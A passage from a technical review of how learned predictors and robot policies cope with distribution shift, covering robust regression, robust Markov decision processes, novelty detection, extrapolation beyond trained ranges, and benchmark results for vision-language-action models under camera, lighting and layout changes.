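Anchor regression and a related method called DRIG had the lowest errors when no cells came from new directions, but both did worse than ordinary least squares when 33% or more did. The predictor that minimised the worst-case robust risk did better than ordinary least squares, and its advantage grew with the share of cells from new directions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew stronger, while the errors of anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction rose considerably. Kostin and colleagues plot average squared errors of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

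This is encouraging because real genes need not follow the linear model that the theorem assumes. However, every problem had only three inputs, and the team set γ to 50 and C to 1. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if designers badly misjudged these values or if the predictor worked from images.

### Robust Markov decision processes

An agent makes a sequence of decisions, so a change can affect it at every step. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function T with a set 𝒯 of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy π with the best guaranteed return:

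maximise over π: min over T in 𝒯: E[return of π under T].

Taking the minimum is like letting an opponent who knows the policy pick the worst transition function in 𝒯. For the block-pushing robot, 𝒯 might contain a transition function for every friction value between 0.3 and 0.8, even though all training took place at 0.5. The designers would have to work out those functions from physics or a simulator.

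The problem is much easier to solve if the opponent can choose separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. This condition is called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, shows that it guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, along with an equation for the value of each state. If the opponent chooses separately for each pair of state s and action a, the equation is

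V(s) = max over a: min over T in 𝒯(s, a): [R(s, a) + discount × expected V(next state)].

A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly.

Rectangularity can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose the robot has to push a block in two stages. On a rough table, the first push fails 40% of the time and the second always works. On a slick table, the first always works and the second fails 40% of the time. The robot therefore succeeds 60% of the time on either table. But a rectangular set also includes the case where the table is rough for the first push and slick for the second, which lowers the worst-case success rate to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the robot also had a slower method that worked half the time on any table, it would choose that method, even though pushing works 60% of the time on both tables.

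Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, review this trade-off and give a new proof that the problem without rectangularity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Some intermediate sets are less pessimistic. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the transitions in all states are mixtures of a few shared components, and the opponent can alter only the components. With the same overall allowance for uncertainty, this gave a less pessimistic estimate of the worst-case reward than a set that varied state by state. The policies from the two sets performed about equally well when the transitions did not change. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two kinds of set for problems where the transitions are related in some states but not in others.

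### Noticing an unfamiliar situation and asking for help

An agent doesn't have to be cautious all the time if it can tell when conditions have changed. Novelty detection means trying to recognise inputs unlike those in training. A simple detector scores each input by its distance from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The agent can then stop, switch to a safer policy or defer to a person.

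In the two-feature example, the predictor could use the weights (1, 1.5) and raise an alarm whenever the second feature is more than 3 away from its usual average. If the noise is normally distributed, the alarm is raised in about 0.3% of cases under training conditions and in 84% after the shift of 4. The predictor then keeps its error of 1 under training conditions, and a person handles most of the cases where it might be badly wrong.

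The shift is easy to detect because it changes an input, but a change in friction may not. Suppose someone replaces the table top with a rougher one that looks the same. The camera image and the scale reading have the same distribution as before, so any score the robot calculates from them does too. A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of training episodes will therefore raise an alarm in 1% of episodes on the new table. A more sophisticated detector would do no better, because the inputs contain no information about the friction. Yet a harmless new colour on the table top might set off the alarm every time.

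The robot could still notice the change when a push goes differently from what it predicted, but only after it has acted, and not in every case. It can't detect a change in what the designers want this way. If they now want blocks at the right edge but leave the mark at the left, the robot sees nothing unusual and every push goes as predicted, so only a person can tell it that the goal has changed.

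Deferring to a person has its own limits. If each of 50 robots makes 1,000 pushes a day and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%, somebody has to answer 500 unnecessary requests a day. The person also needs information the robot lacks, such as the fact that the table top is new. And the robot must have something safe to do while it waits. It can leave a block on a table, but a self-driving car can't safely stop on a motorway.

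### Too much caution, and who chooses the set

Critics object that a worst-case planner may do nothing useful. In the earlier example, a robot gets one push at a 2 kg block, with friction anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 and a penalty if the block flies off the table. A push of 8.88 N never incurs the penalty, but it fails to move the block on the roughest table and earns no reward there. Not pushing also earns no reward, so the two options have the same worst case, and a planner that considers only the worst case has no reason to push. If the possible tables included one with almost no friction, even a gentle push would risk the penalty, so the planner would not push.

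Supporters can answer that the worst case need not be the only criterion. The designers could require that the robot never incurs the penalty, then maximise the average reward among the remaining policies. This rule selects the 8.88 N push. Anchor regression makes a similar compromise through γ, and a detector allows the agent to be cautious only when inputs are unfamiliar. The right amount of caution also depends on how much damage a failure would do. A warehouse can tolerate a few blocks on the floor, but a hospital may reasonably accept a lower average success rate to rule out a fatal dose.

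The choice of the set is harder to defend. Someone has to decide that t will not exceed 10, or that the second weight lies between −2 and 2, and the guarantee no longer holds if that person is wrong. Any list of named changes is likely to omit a factor that nobody knows about. Enlarging the set reduces the risk of false assurance, but a set that is too large leads back to excessive caution.

Supporters reply that a worst-case method at least requires designers to write down their assumptions, so others can challenge them. Ordinary least squares also predicts what happens when the second feature rises by 4, even though nobody has decided that its weight of 1.5 should apply there.

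Designers can also use the calculation to choose which data to collect next. Kostin and colleagues suggest finding the possible world in which the current predictor does worst, and using it to choose the next intervention. In the two-feature example, that means adding a training environment where the second feature is shifted by 4. The current predictor's average squared error there would be 5 in world A and 1 in world B, so the designers would learn which world they are in and no longer need to guard against the other.

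## How far agents generalise to new values of a varied factor

Designers can turn a fixed factor into a varied one by adding an environment with a new value, but they can include only some of the values an agent may later meet. Suppose the block-pushing robot has trained on blocks of 1 to 3 kg and now has to push one of 6 kg on the same table. If it learned the rule force = 4.9 × mass, it pushes with the correct 29.4 N. If it copies its action from the most similar training case, it pushes with 14.7 N, the force for a 3 kg block, and the 6 kg block does not move. Both policies succeed on every training block, so we cannot tell from the training results which one the robot learned.

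Inside the trained range, the choice between these policies matters much less. If the training blocks weighed 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 kg, the copying robot would push a 2 kg block with either 7.35 or 12.25 N, when it needs 9.8 N. With a training block every 0.1 kg, its force would be off by at most 0.25 N. Training on more values inside the range can therefore make up for a crude rule, as long as the right action changes smoothly with the factor. It does not help with the 6 kg block, which the copying robot still pushes with 14.7 N.

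Some factors have no intermediate values. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which one factor reverses the effect of the agent's commands and another swaps commands between motors. The two settings of such a factor usually require incompatible policies, so an average of the two policies may fail in both.

### Interventions inside and outside the support

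Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when training data are enough to predict what happens after an intervention. The result also forms a chapter of a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, Jakobsen (2021), *Causality and Generalizability*. In their model, an outcome Y depends on inputs X:

Y = f(X) + noise.

Hidden variables may affect both X and the noise. For the robot, X could be the block's mass and Y the force needed.

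A set of interventions on X is support-reducing if it produces only values of X within the training support, and support-extending if it produces any value outside that support. For a robot trained on all masses from 1 to 3 kg, using a 2 kg block is support-reducing and using a 6 kg block is support-extending.

For support-reducing interventions, Christiansen and colleagues prove that unlimited training data are enough to find a predictor whose worst-case squared error is as close as one likes to the lowest possible. The function f can have any shape, but two conditions must hold:

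- The training data identify f throughout the support. Covering the values is not enough by itself, as the medical example with blood pressure showed.
- Either at least one of the interventions cuts X off from the hidden variables, as random assignment does, or all of them leave the hidden variables' influence on X as it was. Adding 1 kg to every block is an intervention of the second kind.

Support-extending interventions require a third condition, which is that any two functions the designers consider possible must agree everywhere if they agree on the training support. Straight lines satisfy this because two points determine a line. Continuous functions in general do not, since one could equal 4.9 × mass up to 3 kg and then climb to 1,000 N at 6 kg. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f could be any continuous function, then for every predictor some possible world fits the training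 data and makes that predictor's worst-case error arbitrarily far above the best achievable.

Suppose the designers make only the weaker assumption that the required force never changes by more than 4.9 N per kilogram. Two functions that obey this limit and agree up to 3 kg can differ by at most 9.8 N (2 × 4.9 N) for each kilogram above 3 kg. The largest possible difference is 0.98 N at 3.1 kg, which may be tolerable, but 29.4 N at 6 kg, which is as large as the correct force.

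### New combinations and additive structure

A new combination of familiar values also lies outside the support, so an agent needs an assumption about the form of f to handle it.

The simplest such assumption is that the factors have separate effects that add up:

f(mass, friction) = p(mass) + q(friction).

Consider again the robot that handled only 1 kg blocks on its rough table, where friction was 0.8. If the effects add up, the force for a 3 kg block on the rough table is

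f(3, 0.8) = f(3, 0.5) + f(1, 0.8) − f(1, 0.5).

All three terms on the right occur in training, so the data determine the answer even if p and q are complicated curves. Additive functions on these masses and tables satisfy the third condition that Christiansen and colleagues set, so their theorem covers this case. With ten factors of ten values each, determining an additive function takes 91 contexts instead of ten billion, because it takes one starting context and one more for each of the nine other values of each factor.

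But for the block, this formula gives the same wrong answer as before, 17.64 N, because the effects of mass and friction multiply. If the designers instead assume that the logarithms of the effects add, the prediction becomes 14.7 × 7.84 / 4.9 = 23.52 N, which is correct. Testing one 2 kg block on the rough table would show which assumption is right.

An agent usually has no such formula, and tests of agents rarely isolate this problem. When researchers draw every factor independently from its full range, training covers all regions of the space of combinations, so a new draw mostly tests interpolation. LocoFormer's success on unfamiliar robots is encouraging, since each robot has its own mix of masses, joint limits and motor settings. But the test did not hold out chosen combinations of values that each appeared in training, so it does not show how much the policy can recombine familiar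 values.

### Extending a curve past its last data point

Designers can build the assumed form into the method to handle values outside the trained range. NILE, a method by Christiansen and colleagues, does this by fitting a flexible curve inside the range and extending it in a straight line beyond. It corrects for hidden variables by using a recorded variable that influences X from outside the system.

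The NILE experiments used simulated data sets of 200 examples each. A flexible method with no rule for extrapolation did slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse under strong interventions outside it. An ordinary regression that, like NILE, extrapolated in a straight line performed as well as NILE when no hidden variable affected both X and Y. In that case, the straight-line assumption explains the success outside the range. NILE's causal correction mattered only when there was such a hidden variable. All the simulated curves did continue in a straight line, so the experiments don't test how much error the assumption causes when it is wrong.

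Designers may know how an environment responds to a small change in a factor without knowing the whole curve. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses such knowledge to create artificial training data. When the transitions are deterministic, the method takes a recorded transition from context c₀ and shifts the next state by

(rate of change with the context) × (c − c₀),

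with a similar correction to the reward. The agent then trains on the shifted records as if they came from context c. For a fixed policy, and if transitions and rewards are smooth enough, the paper proves that the error in the estimated return is at most proportional to the square of the distance between c and c₀.

A push of 30 N on the original table shows how quickly such an approximation can fail. The block accelerates at (30/mass − 4.9) m/s², with mass in kilograms. At 2 kg, the acceleration is 10.1 m/s² and falls at a rate of 7.5 m/s² per extra kilogram.

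| Mass | Estimate from the rate at 2 kg | True acceleration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kg | 8.6 | 8.74 | 0.14 |
| 2.4 kg | 7.1 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 kg | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 kg | −19.9 | 0.1 | 20 |

Doubling the distance from 0.2 to 0.4 kg nearly quadruples the error. At 6 kg the estimate is absurd. The method is useful near the training context if the designers can supply the rate of change for every recorded transition.

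### Unseen actions with familiar effects

A setting that nobody has used may produce conditions that have occurred many times for other reasons, so whether a value is new can depend on which variable is considered. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) uses this to predict the effects of interventions outside the trained range.

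Suppose a heater warms a store of medicine. A is the heater setting, Z is how far the store's temperature is from the ideal, V is the effect of the weather, and Y is the damage to the medicine. The general model is

Z = M × A + V

Y = ℓ(Z) + U,

where M is an unknown matrix (here just a number), ℓ can be any sufficiently smooth function, and U is noise that may be related to V. For instance, warm weather may also be humid, which could damage the medicine directly. The setting A is independent of V and U.

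Take M = 1, let V have a normal distribution with variance 1, and let the damage be Z² on average. The average damage at setting a is then a² + 1. Training covers settings from −1 to 1. If the designers record only A and Y, they see the average damage rise from 1 at a = 0 to 2 at a = ±1, and they could extend this curve beyond the trained range in many ways. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the average outcomes at the trained settings do not determine what happens at an unseen one.

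If the designers also record the temperature, they can do better. At setting 1, warm weather pushes the store at least 3 degrees above the ideal about 2% of the time, so the data include the damage at temperatures that a setting of 3 would make common. The average damage at a new setting a* is

E[Y after do(A = a*)] = E[ℓ(M × a* + V)].

For a* = 3 this is the average of (3 + V)², or 10. The function ℓ doesn't have to be linear, because V can take any value and the training data eventually cover every temperature. The assumption about functional form now applies to the link between heater and temperature. If the heater reached its maximum output at setting 2, the prediction for setting 3 would be wrong, and we couldn't detect this from data on settings from −1 to 1.

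Because V and U are connected, a plain regression of damage on temperature would also pick up the effect of humidity. Saengkyongam and colleagues estimate V as the part of the temperature that the heater doesn't explain, then model the damage as ℓ(Z) plus a separate function of V. The heater setting varies independently of the weather, so the same temperature occurs in different weather and the two functions can be told apart.

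### Finding the hidden variable from images

In their full problem, nobody records Z. The learner has images X, each of which corresponds to exactly one Z, and must train an encoder φ to extract it. The linear effect of A provides a test for candidate encoders. For every trained setting a, the encoder must satisfy

E[φ(X) | A = a] = W × a + α

for some fixed W and α. An encoder that returned the cube of the temperature would fail, because its average at setting a is a³ + 3a, which is a curve. The encoder must also be invertible, or it could pass by giving every image the same value.

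Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, an encoder that meets both requirements recovers Z up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant. The result also requires at least as many action variables as hidden ones, and the actions seen in training must fill a region rather than a few isolated points. The recovered features may still be mixtures, such as the sum and difference of a block's position and a lamp's brightness. The function that predicts the outcome can undo this mixing, so extrapolation in this setting does not require one feature per factor.

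Their estimator, Rep4Ex-CF, has four steps:

1. Train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses each image into features and reconstructs the image from them. Add a penalty when the average features do not change linearly with the action.
2. Fit a linear regression of the features on the action. The residuals estimate V, up to the same transformation.
3. Model the outcome as one function of the features plus another function of the residuals.
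4. For a new action, calculate the expected features from the regression, add each recorded residual in turn, and average the predictions of the first function. Training data determine a constant correction.

In a simulation with one hidden variable, z, the outcome followed the curve −2z + 10 sin(z). Saengkyongam and colleagues trained on actions within 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2 of zero. Predictions for actions outside the training range improved as the range widened, and were nearly perfect with the widest. In simulations with 2, 4 and 10 hidden variables, every action variable ranged from −1 to 1 in training and from −3 to −1 in the test. The method had a much lower error than a neural network that predicted the outcome from the actions alone. Its error was about the same as when it received the true hidden variables, so learning the representation reduced accuracy only slightly.

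The method outperformed a network that had no access to the images, so the comparison does not show that its representation is better than another one learned from the same images. The simulations also satisfied the assumption of a linear effect. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, A could be an action, Z the hidden state and Y the reward, but their method predicts the result of a single intervention and does not plan a sequence of actions.

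### Tests of agents inside and outside their trained ranges

In an early systematic test, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied two or three physical factors in each of six simulated control tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, friction ordinarily ranged from 0.5 to 1.1, and in the extreme version from 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4. Joint power and torso density varied in the same way, and in the extreme version all three factors were outside their ordinary ranges at once.

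The next table shows the success rates (%) of two standard learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. "Inside" means the agent was trained and tested on the ordinary range.

| Task | A2C, inside | A2C, outside | PPO, inside | PPO, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100 | 94 | 100 | 86 |
| MountainCar | 84 | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Acrobot | 73 | 67 | 73 | 65 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 90 | 32 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 41 | 95 | 39 |
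| Hopper | 11 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average** | **77** | **64** | **71** | **48** |

Each "outside" score is a geometric mean of three tests. In two of them, the agent had trained at a single default setting, so its factors were fixed. In the third, the agent had trained on the ordinary range and was tested on the extreme one. PPO scored zero on Pendulum because it failed to learn the task even at the default setting. On MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, scores rise outside the range because many extreme settings combine a light car with a strong push, which makes the task easier for any policy.

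Even so, on the two-legged HalfCheetah, both algorithms succeeded in more than 90% of episodes inside the training range but in about 40% outside it. Their success rate fell far less on CartPole. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent will extrapolate on a particular task.

The 2025 tests by Röder and colleagues separate the cases more clearly, since all their agents trained on varied contexts. On the ball-in-cup task, scored from 0 to 1, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 when gravity and string length both stayed within their trained ranges. When both factors were outside those ranges, scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37. When only one was outside, the best score was 0.68.

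On a walking task with varied gravity and motor strength, scores fell from 0.94–0.97 to about 0.70–0.78. Röder and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to test values of motor strength closer to the training range. Part of either drop may also come from settings that are harder for any agent, since a walker with a tenth of the normal motor strength may be unable to walk well.

### Why knowing the new value is not enough

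If an agent fails outside its trained range because it doesn't know the new value, telling it the value should help. Röder and colleagues compared agents that received the true context, agents that had to infer it from recent experience, and one agent that did neither. The table gives their scores outside the trained ranges. The first row is calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

| Agent | Ball in cup, from measurements | Ball in cup, from images | Walker, from measurements |
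|---|---|---|---|
| No context (domain randomisation) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context, added to the encoder only | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context, added throughout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Inferred context, best version | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The true context helped somewhat with the ball and not at all with the walker, and it never brought the score near the level inside the training range. An agent told that gravity is 19.6 still has no experience of acting on values above 14.7. Its network has to extend the learned function beyond the training data, which is the same problem the robot faces with a 6 kg block. Röder and colleagues suspect that agents given the true values overfit to the training contexts. However, inferred context did not always do better. When the walker worked from images, an agent with the true context scored 0.78 and the best agent with an inferred context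 scored 0.76.

The inferred context also did not separate the factors cleanly, so clean separation does not explain its advantage. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential of its eight numbers, the agent's world model predicted that the ball would move as if gravity had increased and the string had become shorter. Combining the two factors may be sensible, since the period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of string length to gravity. Many pairs of values outside the trained ranges have a ratio that also occurs within them. For example, doubling both the highest trained gravity and the string length that went with it leaves the period unchanged. An agent that tracked the ratio could time its swings correctly for such pairs, though it might still misjudge the force needed.

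A representation can turn some extrapolation into interpolation, as the temperature of the medicine store did. Such a representation helps when the new value acts through a quantity that already varied widely in training. Otherwise, the agent's success depends on how its network happens to extrapolate beyond the training values.

Variation in training can also favour a policy that needs little precision. Packer and colleagues noticed that HalfCheetah agents trained on varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than those trained at one setting. They suggest that this gait made the agents slower but harder to knock over. Such a policy can work somewhat beyond the trained range without representing friction or density, though the scores of about 40% show that this margin was limited.

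Designers who can't justify a functional form can still widen the range of training values. Christiansen and colleagues describe data augmentation, such as rotating images or changing their colours, as a way to enlarge the support. Training the robot on blocks up to 6 kg would correct even the policy that copies its nearest case, but would leave the same uncertainty about a 12 kg block.

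## What happens in tests when a factor fixed in training changes

Supporters of domain randomisation hope that varying some factors in training will also make an agent robust to changes in a factor that stayed fixed. An ideal test would train two agents with the same factor fixed, vary the other factors much more for one agent than for the other, and then change the fixed factor. Few experiments have exactly this design, but several with robot arms come close.

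### A robot whose camera angle never changed

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. The robot had a camera in its head and picked up objects such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps. It learned by imitating more than 115,000 human demonstrations, which covered 13 skills, over 100 objects, three tables and three locations. The head kept the same angle in every demonstration, so camera angle was a fixed factor.

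The team then changed one factor at a time and ran 12 trials for each new value. They put patterned paper on the work surface to create new table textures, and put the same paper on the wall behind it to create new backgrounds.

| Change | Success | Variation in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | |
| New backgrounds | 88.9% | Considerable |
| New lighting | 83.3% | Less than for backgrounds |
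| New distractor objects | 80.6% | Less than for backgrounds |
| New table textures | 52.8% | Three tables |
| New camera angles | 45.8% | None |

Changing the camera, which was fixed in training, caused the largest drop in performance, but new table textures caused almost as large a drop, even though the table had varied a little in training. The camera result comes from 24 trials and the table result from 36, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

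The robot still succeeded in nearly half its trials with the new camera angles. This may be because objects had appeared at different positions in its training images, even though its head angle was fixed. Its base started from a different position in each demonstration, so it had seen the table from several places. Xie and colleagues also cropped the training images at random, which shifts objects within the image roughly as a small turn of the head would. Cropping helped most with new camera angles and new table textures.

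Another comparison gives more direct evidence on whether variety in some factors protects against change in others. The setting used in the tests supplied 35.2% of the demonstrations. The rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser, with the head at the same angle. A policy trained on all the data did better across the changes than one trained only on demonstrations from the test setting, although the camera angle did not change in either policy's training data.

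However, the full data set was nearly three times as large as the narrower one. When Xie and colleagues cut it to the same size, the two policies performed about equally well under most changes, but with new distractors the policy trained on more varied data did much worse, at 44.4% against 75.0%. Variety gave no general advantage at equal size, though the policy trained on the varied set achieved similar results with far fewer demonstrations of the tested skill.

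### Factor World

For tests in simulation, the same team built Factor World, which has 19 tasks and 11 adjustable factors. They used three of the tasks and seven of the factors, including camera position, lighting and table height. Every training environment had its own value for each factor.

With five training environments, changing one factor to a new value lowered the success rate by as much as 40 percentage points. With 100 environments, the largest drop was less than 10 points. The number of demonstrations per task stayed the same, so the improvement came from the greater variety of environments, not from extra data.

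These results concern new values of factors that varied in training. Camera position varied along with everything else, so an agent trained in 100 environments had seen more camera positions as well as more textures and lights. We can't tell how much each of these helped when the camera moved to a new position in the test. To find out whether variety in other factors protects against a camera change, the designers would have to keep the camera in one place in all 100 environments and move it only in the test.

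### Newer models under the same kinds of change

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually pretrain them on a large collection of robot recordings, then fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks. A factor can therefore vary in pretraining but be fixed in fine-tuning.

Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a common test made up of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this score is weak evidence of generalisation. The standard test repeats each training task with the same instruction, objects, background and lighting, and moves the objects so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference.

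*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change, including moving or turning the outside camera and starting the robot arm in a different posture. The table gives success rates (%) for four models. OpenVLA-OFT normally also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and the second column shows a version trained without the wrist camera. The other two are π0 and π0-fast, a variant that encodes movements differently.

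| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Outside camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
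| Robot's starting posture | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |

As on the earlier real robot, new backgrounds and lighting usually reduced performance less than a new camera position did. A new starting posture, which Xie and colleagues did not test, reduced it even more for three of these four models, possibly because a new background leaves the correct movement unchanged, while a new posture requires a movement that the demonstrations do not contain.

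The wrist camera made a large difference because the test moved only the outside camera and left the wrist view familiar. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with a black image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. Blacking out both views reduced success almost to zero. The wrist camera therefore protected these models by giving them an input that the change did not affect, rather than by teaching them to understand new viewpoints.

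Pretraining on varied data did not reliably help. The original OpenVLA was pretrained on over 970,000 recordings of several kinds of robot, presumably with cameras in many different places. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, it succeeded in only 1.1% of trials when the camera moved. π0 succeeded in 15.8% of such trials and π0-fast in 66.4%, which suggests that the effect of a camera change depends heavily on the model's design.

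### Moving the objects

Tests give different results for how well models perform when objects are moved. π0 succeeded in 70.4% of trials with altered layouts in LIBERO-Plus. In LIBERO-PRO, the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA fell to zero once an object was more than about 0.2 units from its usual place. π0.5, a newer model in the same series as π0, still succeeded in some trials at distances up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time after position changes, while the other two models never succeeded.

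This is partly because Fei and colleagues combined two changes under "layout". Some tests added distracting objects, which hardly affected several of the models, and others moved the target, which affected them much more. How far the target moves also matters, so a single score for "new positions" is hard to interpret without the distances.

Zhou and colleagues also observed that when the robots failed, they often reached for the place where the object had been in training. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper at the bottle's usual position. These robots had apparently learned a movement suited to the scene, which worked as long as the bottle's position was almost fixed.

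### Does pretraining protect against visual changes?

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh et al., 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model without pretraining. Both models were trained on 100 demonstrations per task, with none of the test changes present. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of change. Each combination of task and change had 200 trials.

Under visual changes, ACT's success rate fell by an average of about 29 percentage points with either one arm or two, while π0.5's fell by about 8 points with one arm and 10 with two. This supports the idea that pretraining on varied images protects against changes in visual factors that are fixed in later training.

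However, the difference between π0.5 and ACT has other possible explanations. The vision network in π0.5 has about 400 million parameters, compared with 11 million in ACT. π0.5 also had less room to drop, because on the unaltered tasks it succeeded 21.2% of the time with one arm and 12.6% with two, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. When averaging the drops, Morgan and colleagues left out tasks where a model's original success rate was below 10%, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

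Pretraining helped less when the objects' starting positions and orientations changed. With one arm, random starting poses reduced success by 12.9% for π0.5 and 21.8% for ACT. With two arms, the reductions were 51.4% and 40.9%. Larger objects sometimes made a task easier, such as scooping up a banana, so the average over all physical changes understates the effect of new poses.

Morgan and colleagues checked some of the simulated results on a real arm, using ACT, five tasks and six kinds of change. They divided each success rate by the rate on the unaltered task, and the resulting simulated and real figures differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. The simulator is therefore a useful guide to which changes reduce success more, at least for this model, but small differences between changes in simulation may not hold on a real arm.

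### What further training on varied data changed

Fei and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the ideal test. They took a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 further recordings. In these they varied the camera, lighting, background, image noise and wording of the instructions, and added distracting objects. They did not vary the robot's starting posture or move the target objects.

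The next table gives success rates on their final set of 10,030 test tasks. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows the share of the original failures that the extra training removed.

| Factor | Varied in the extra data | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
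| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Object layout | Distractors only | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Wording of the instruction | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Starting posture | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

The model handled camera changes much better but still failed in about 70% of trials with a new starting posture. This is partly because the team made the new recordings by replaying the movements from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the replays that succeeded. The new data therefore included the same movements in many different-looking scenes, but had no examples of how to start from another posture.

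Success with new postures rose by 8.6 points, so variety in the other factors may have helped a little. But Fei and colleagues did not give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on unaltered scenes, so we can't tell whether the variety or the extra training caused the gain. The camera result is also a fairly mild test of generalisation, because the training angles were only about 5 degrees from the test angles.

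In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 270 basic scenarios and on versions with combined changes. The changes affected what the robot sees, how the scene is arranged, or how the robot's movements are carried out. The robustness score measured how much of its original performance a model kept, with 100 meaning no loss. Across three selected combinations, the average score was only 9.3.

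They then collected scenarios where every model had failed throughout the initial tests, used 45 for training and held back 11. Fine-tuning π0.5 on successful recordings from the training scenarios raised its robustness score on the 11 held-back scenarios by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning it on the LIBERO-Plus data, which contained more recordings but varied one factor at a time, raised the score by 10.9 points.

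The larger gain came from training on the same combination of changes used in the test, although the scenarios were new. This result supports varying the factors that designers expect to change, but does not show that the model became more robust to factors missing from the extra data.

### When several factors change together

Robots outside a laboratory may meet a new table, new light and a new camera position all at once. Xie and colleagues measured whether two changes make matters worse than one by calculating

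(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the success rates under each change alone and P_AB is the rate under both. A value of zero means that the second change adds no difficulty to the harder one.

In Factor World, the result was between −6% and 6% for 16 of 21 pairs. Similarly, the real robot succeeded 52.8% of the time with new table textures, 55.6% when the background changed as well, and 50.0% when there were also new distractors.

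Fei and colleagues found the opposite with OpenVLA-OFT. Applying the same formula to their results gives losses of 18% to 51% for all 15 pairs they tested. The table shows four of these pairs.

| Two changes | First alone | Second alone | Both | Relative to the harder one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and background | 82.1% | 85.8% | 67.1% | −18% |
| Camera and lighting | 57.3% | 82.1% | 39.7% | −31% |
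| Object layout and image noise | 71.8% | 71.5% | 44.6% | −38% |
| Camera and starting posture | 57.3% | 39.1% | 19.1% | −51% |

Changing two factors at once would be expected to lower success even if the changes did not interact. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time without changes. If changing the camera and changing the starting posture had independent effects, the success rate with both changed would be about 23%, compared with the 19.1% observed. The deviation from independence was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 pairs of changes. Most of the loss therefore comes from the separate effects of the two changes, and a smaller part comes from their interaction.

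The disagreement may have arisen because all the factors in Factor World varied during training, while the LIBERO demonstrations kept most of them fixed. An agent may handle combined changes more easily after experience with each of them. The two studies also used different models, tasks and sizes of change, so this remains a hypothesis.

The results of Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the effects of changes compound. Their average robustness score fell from 16.5 when the changes came from one category to 2.9 when they came from all three. But they deliberately chose combinations that greatly reduced performance without bringing both reference models to zero, so these scores do not represent a typical mixture of changes.

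### A darker room with almost the same image

Changing a factor in the environment does not always change the agent's input. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) tested four policies, including ACT and π0.5, on a small robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. All four were trained on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux. Each made ten attempts in similar light and ten in a much darker room.

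| Measurement | Training | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the work surface, in lux | about 500 | 519 | 45 |
| Brightness of front image (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
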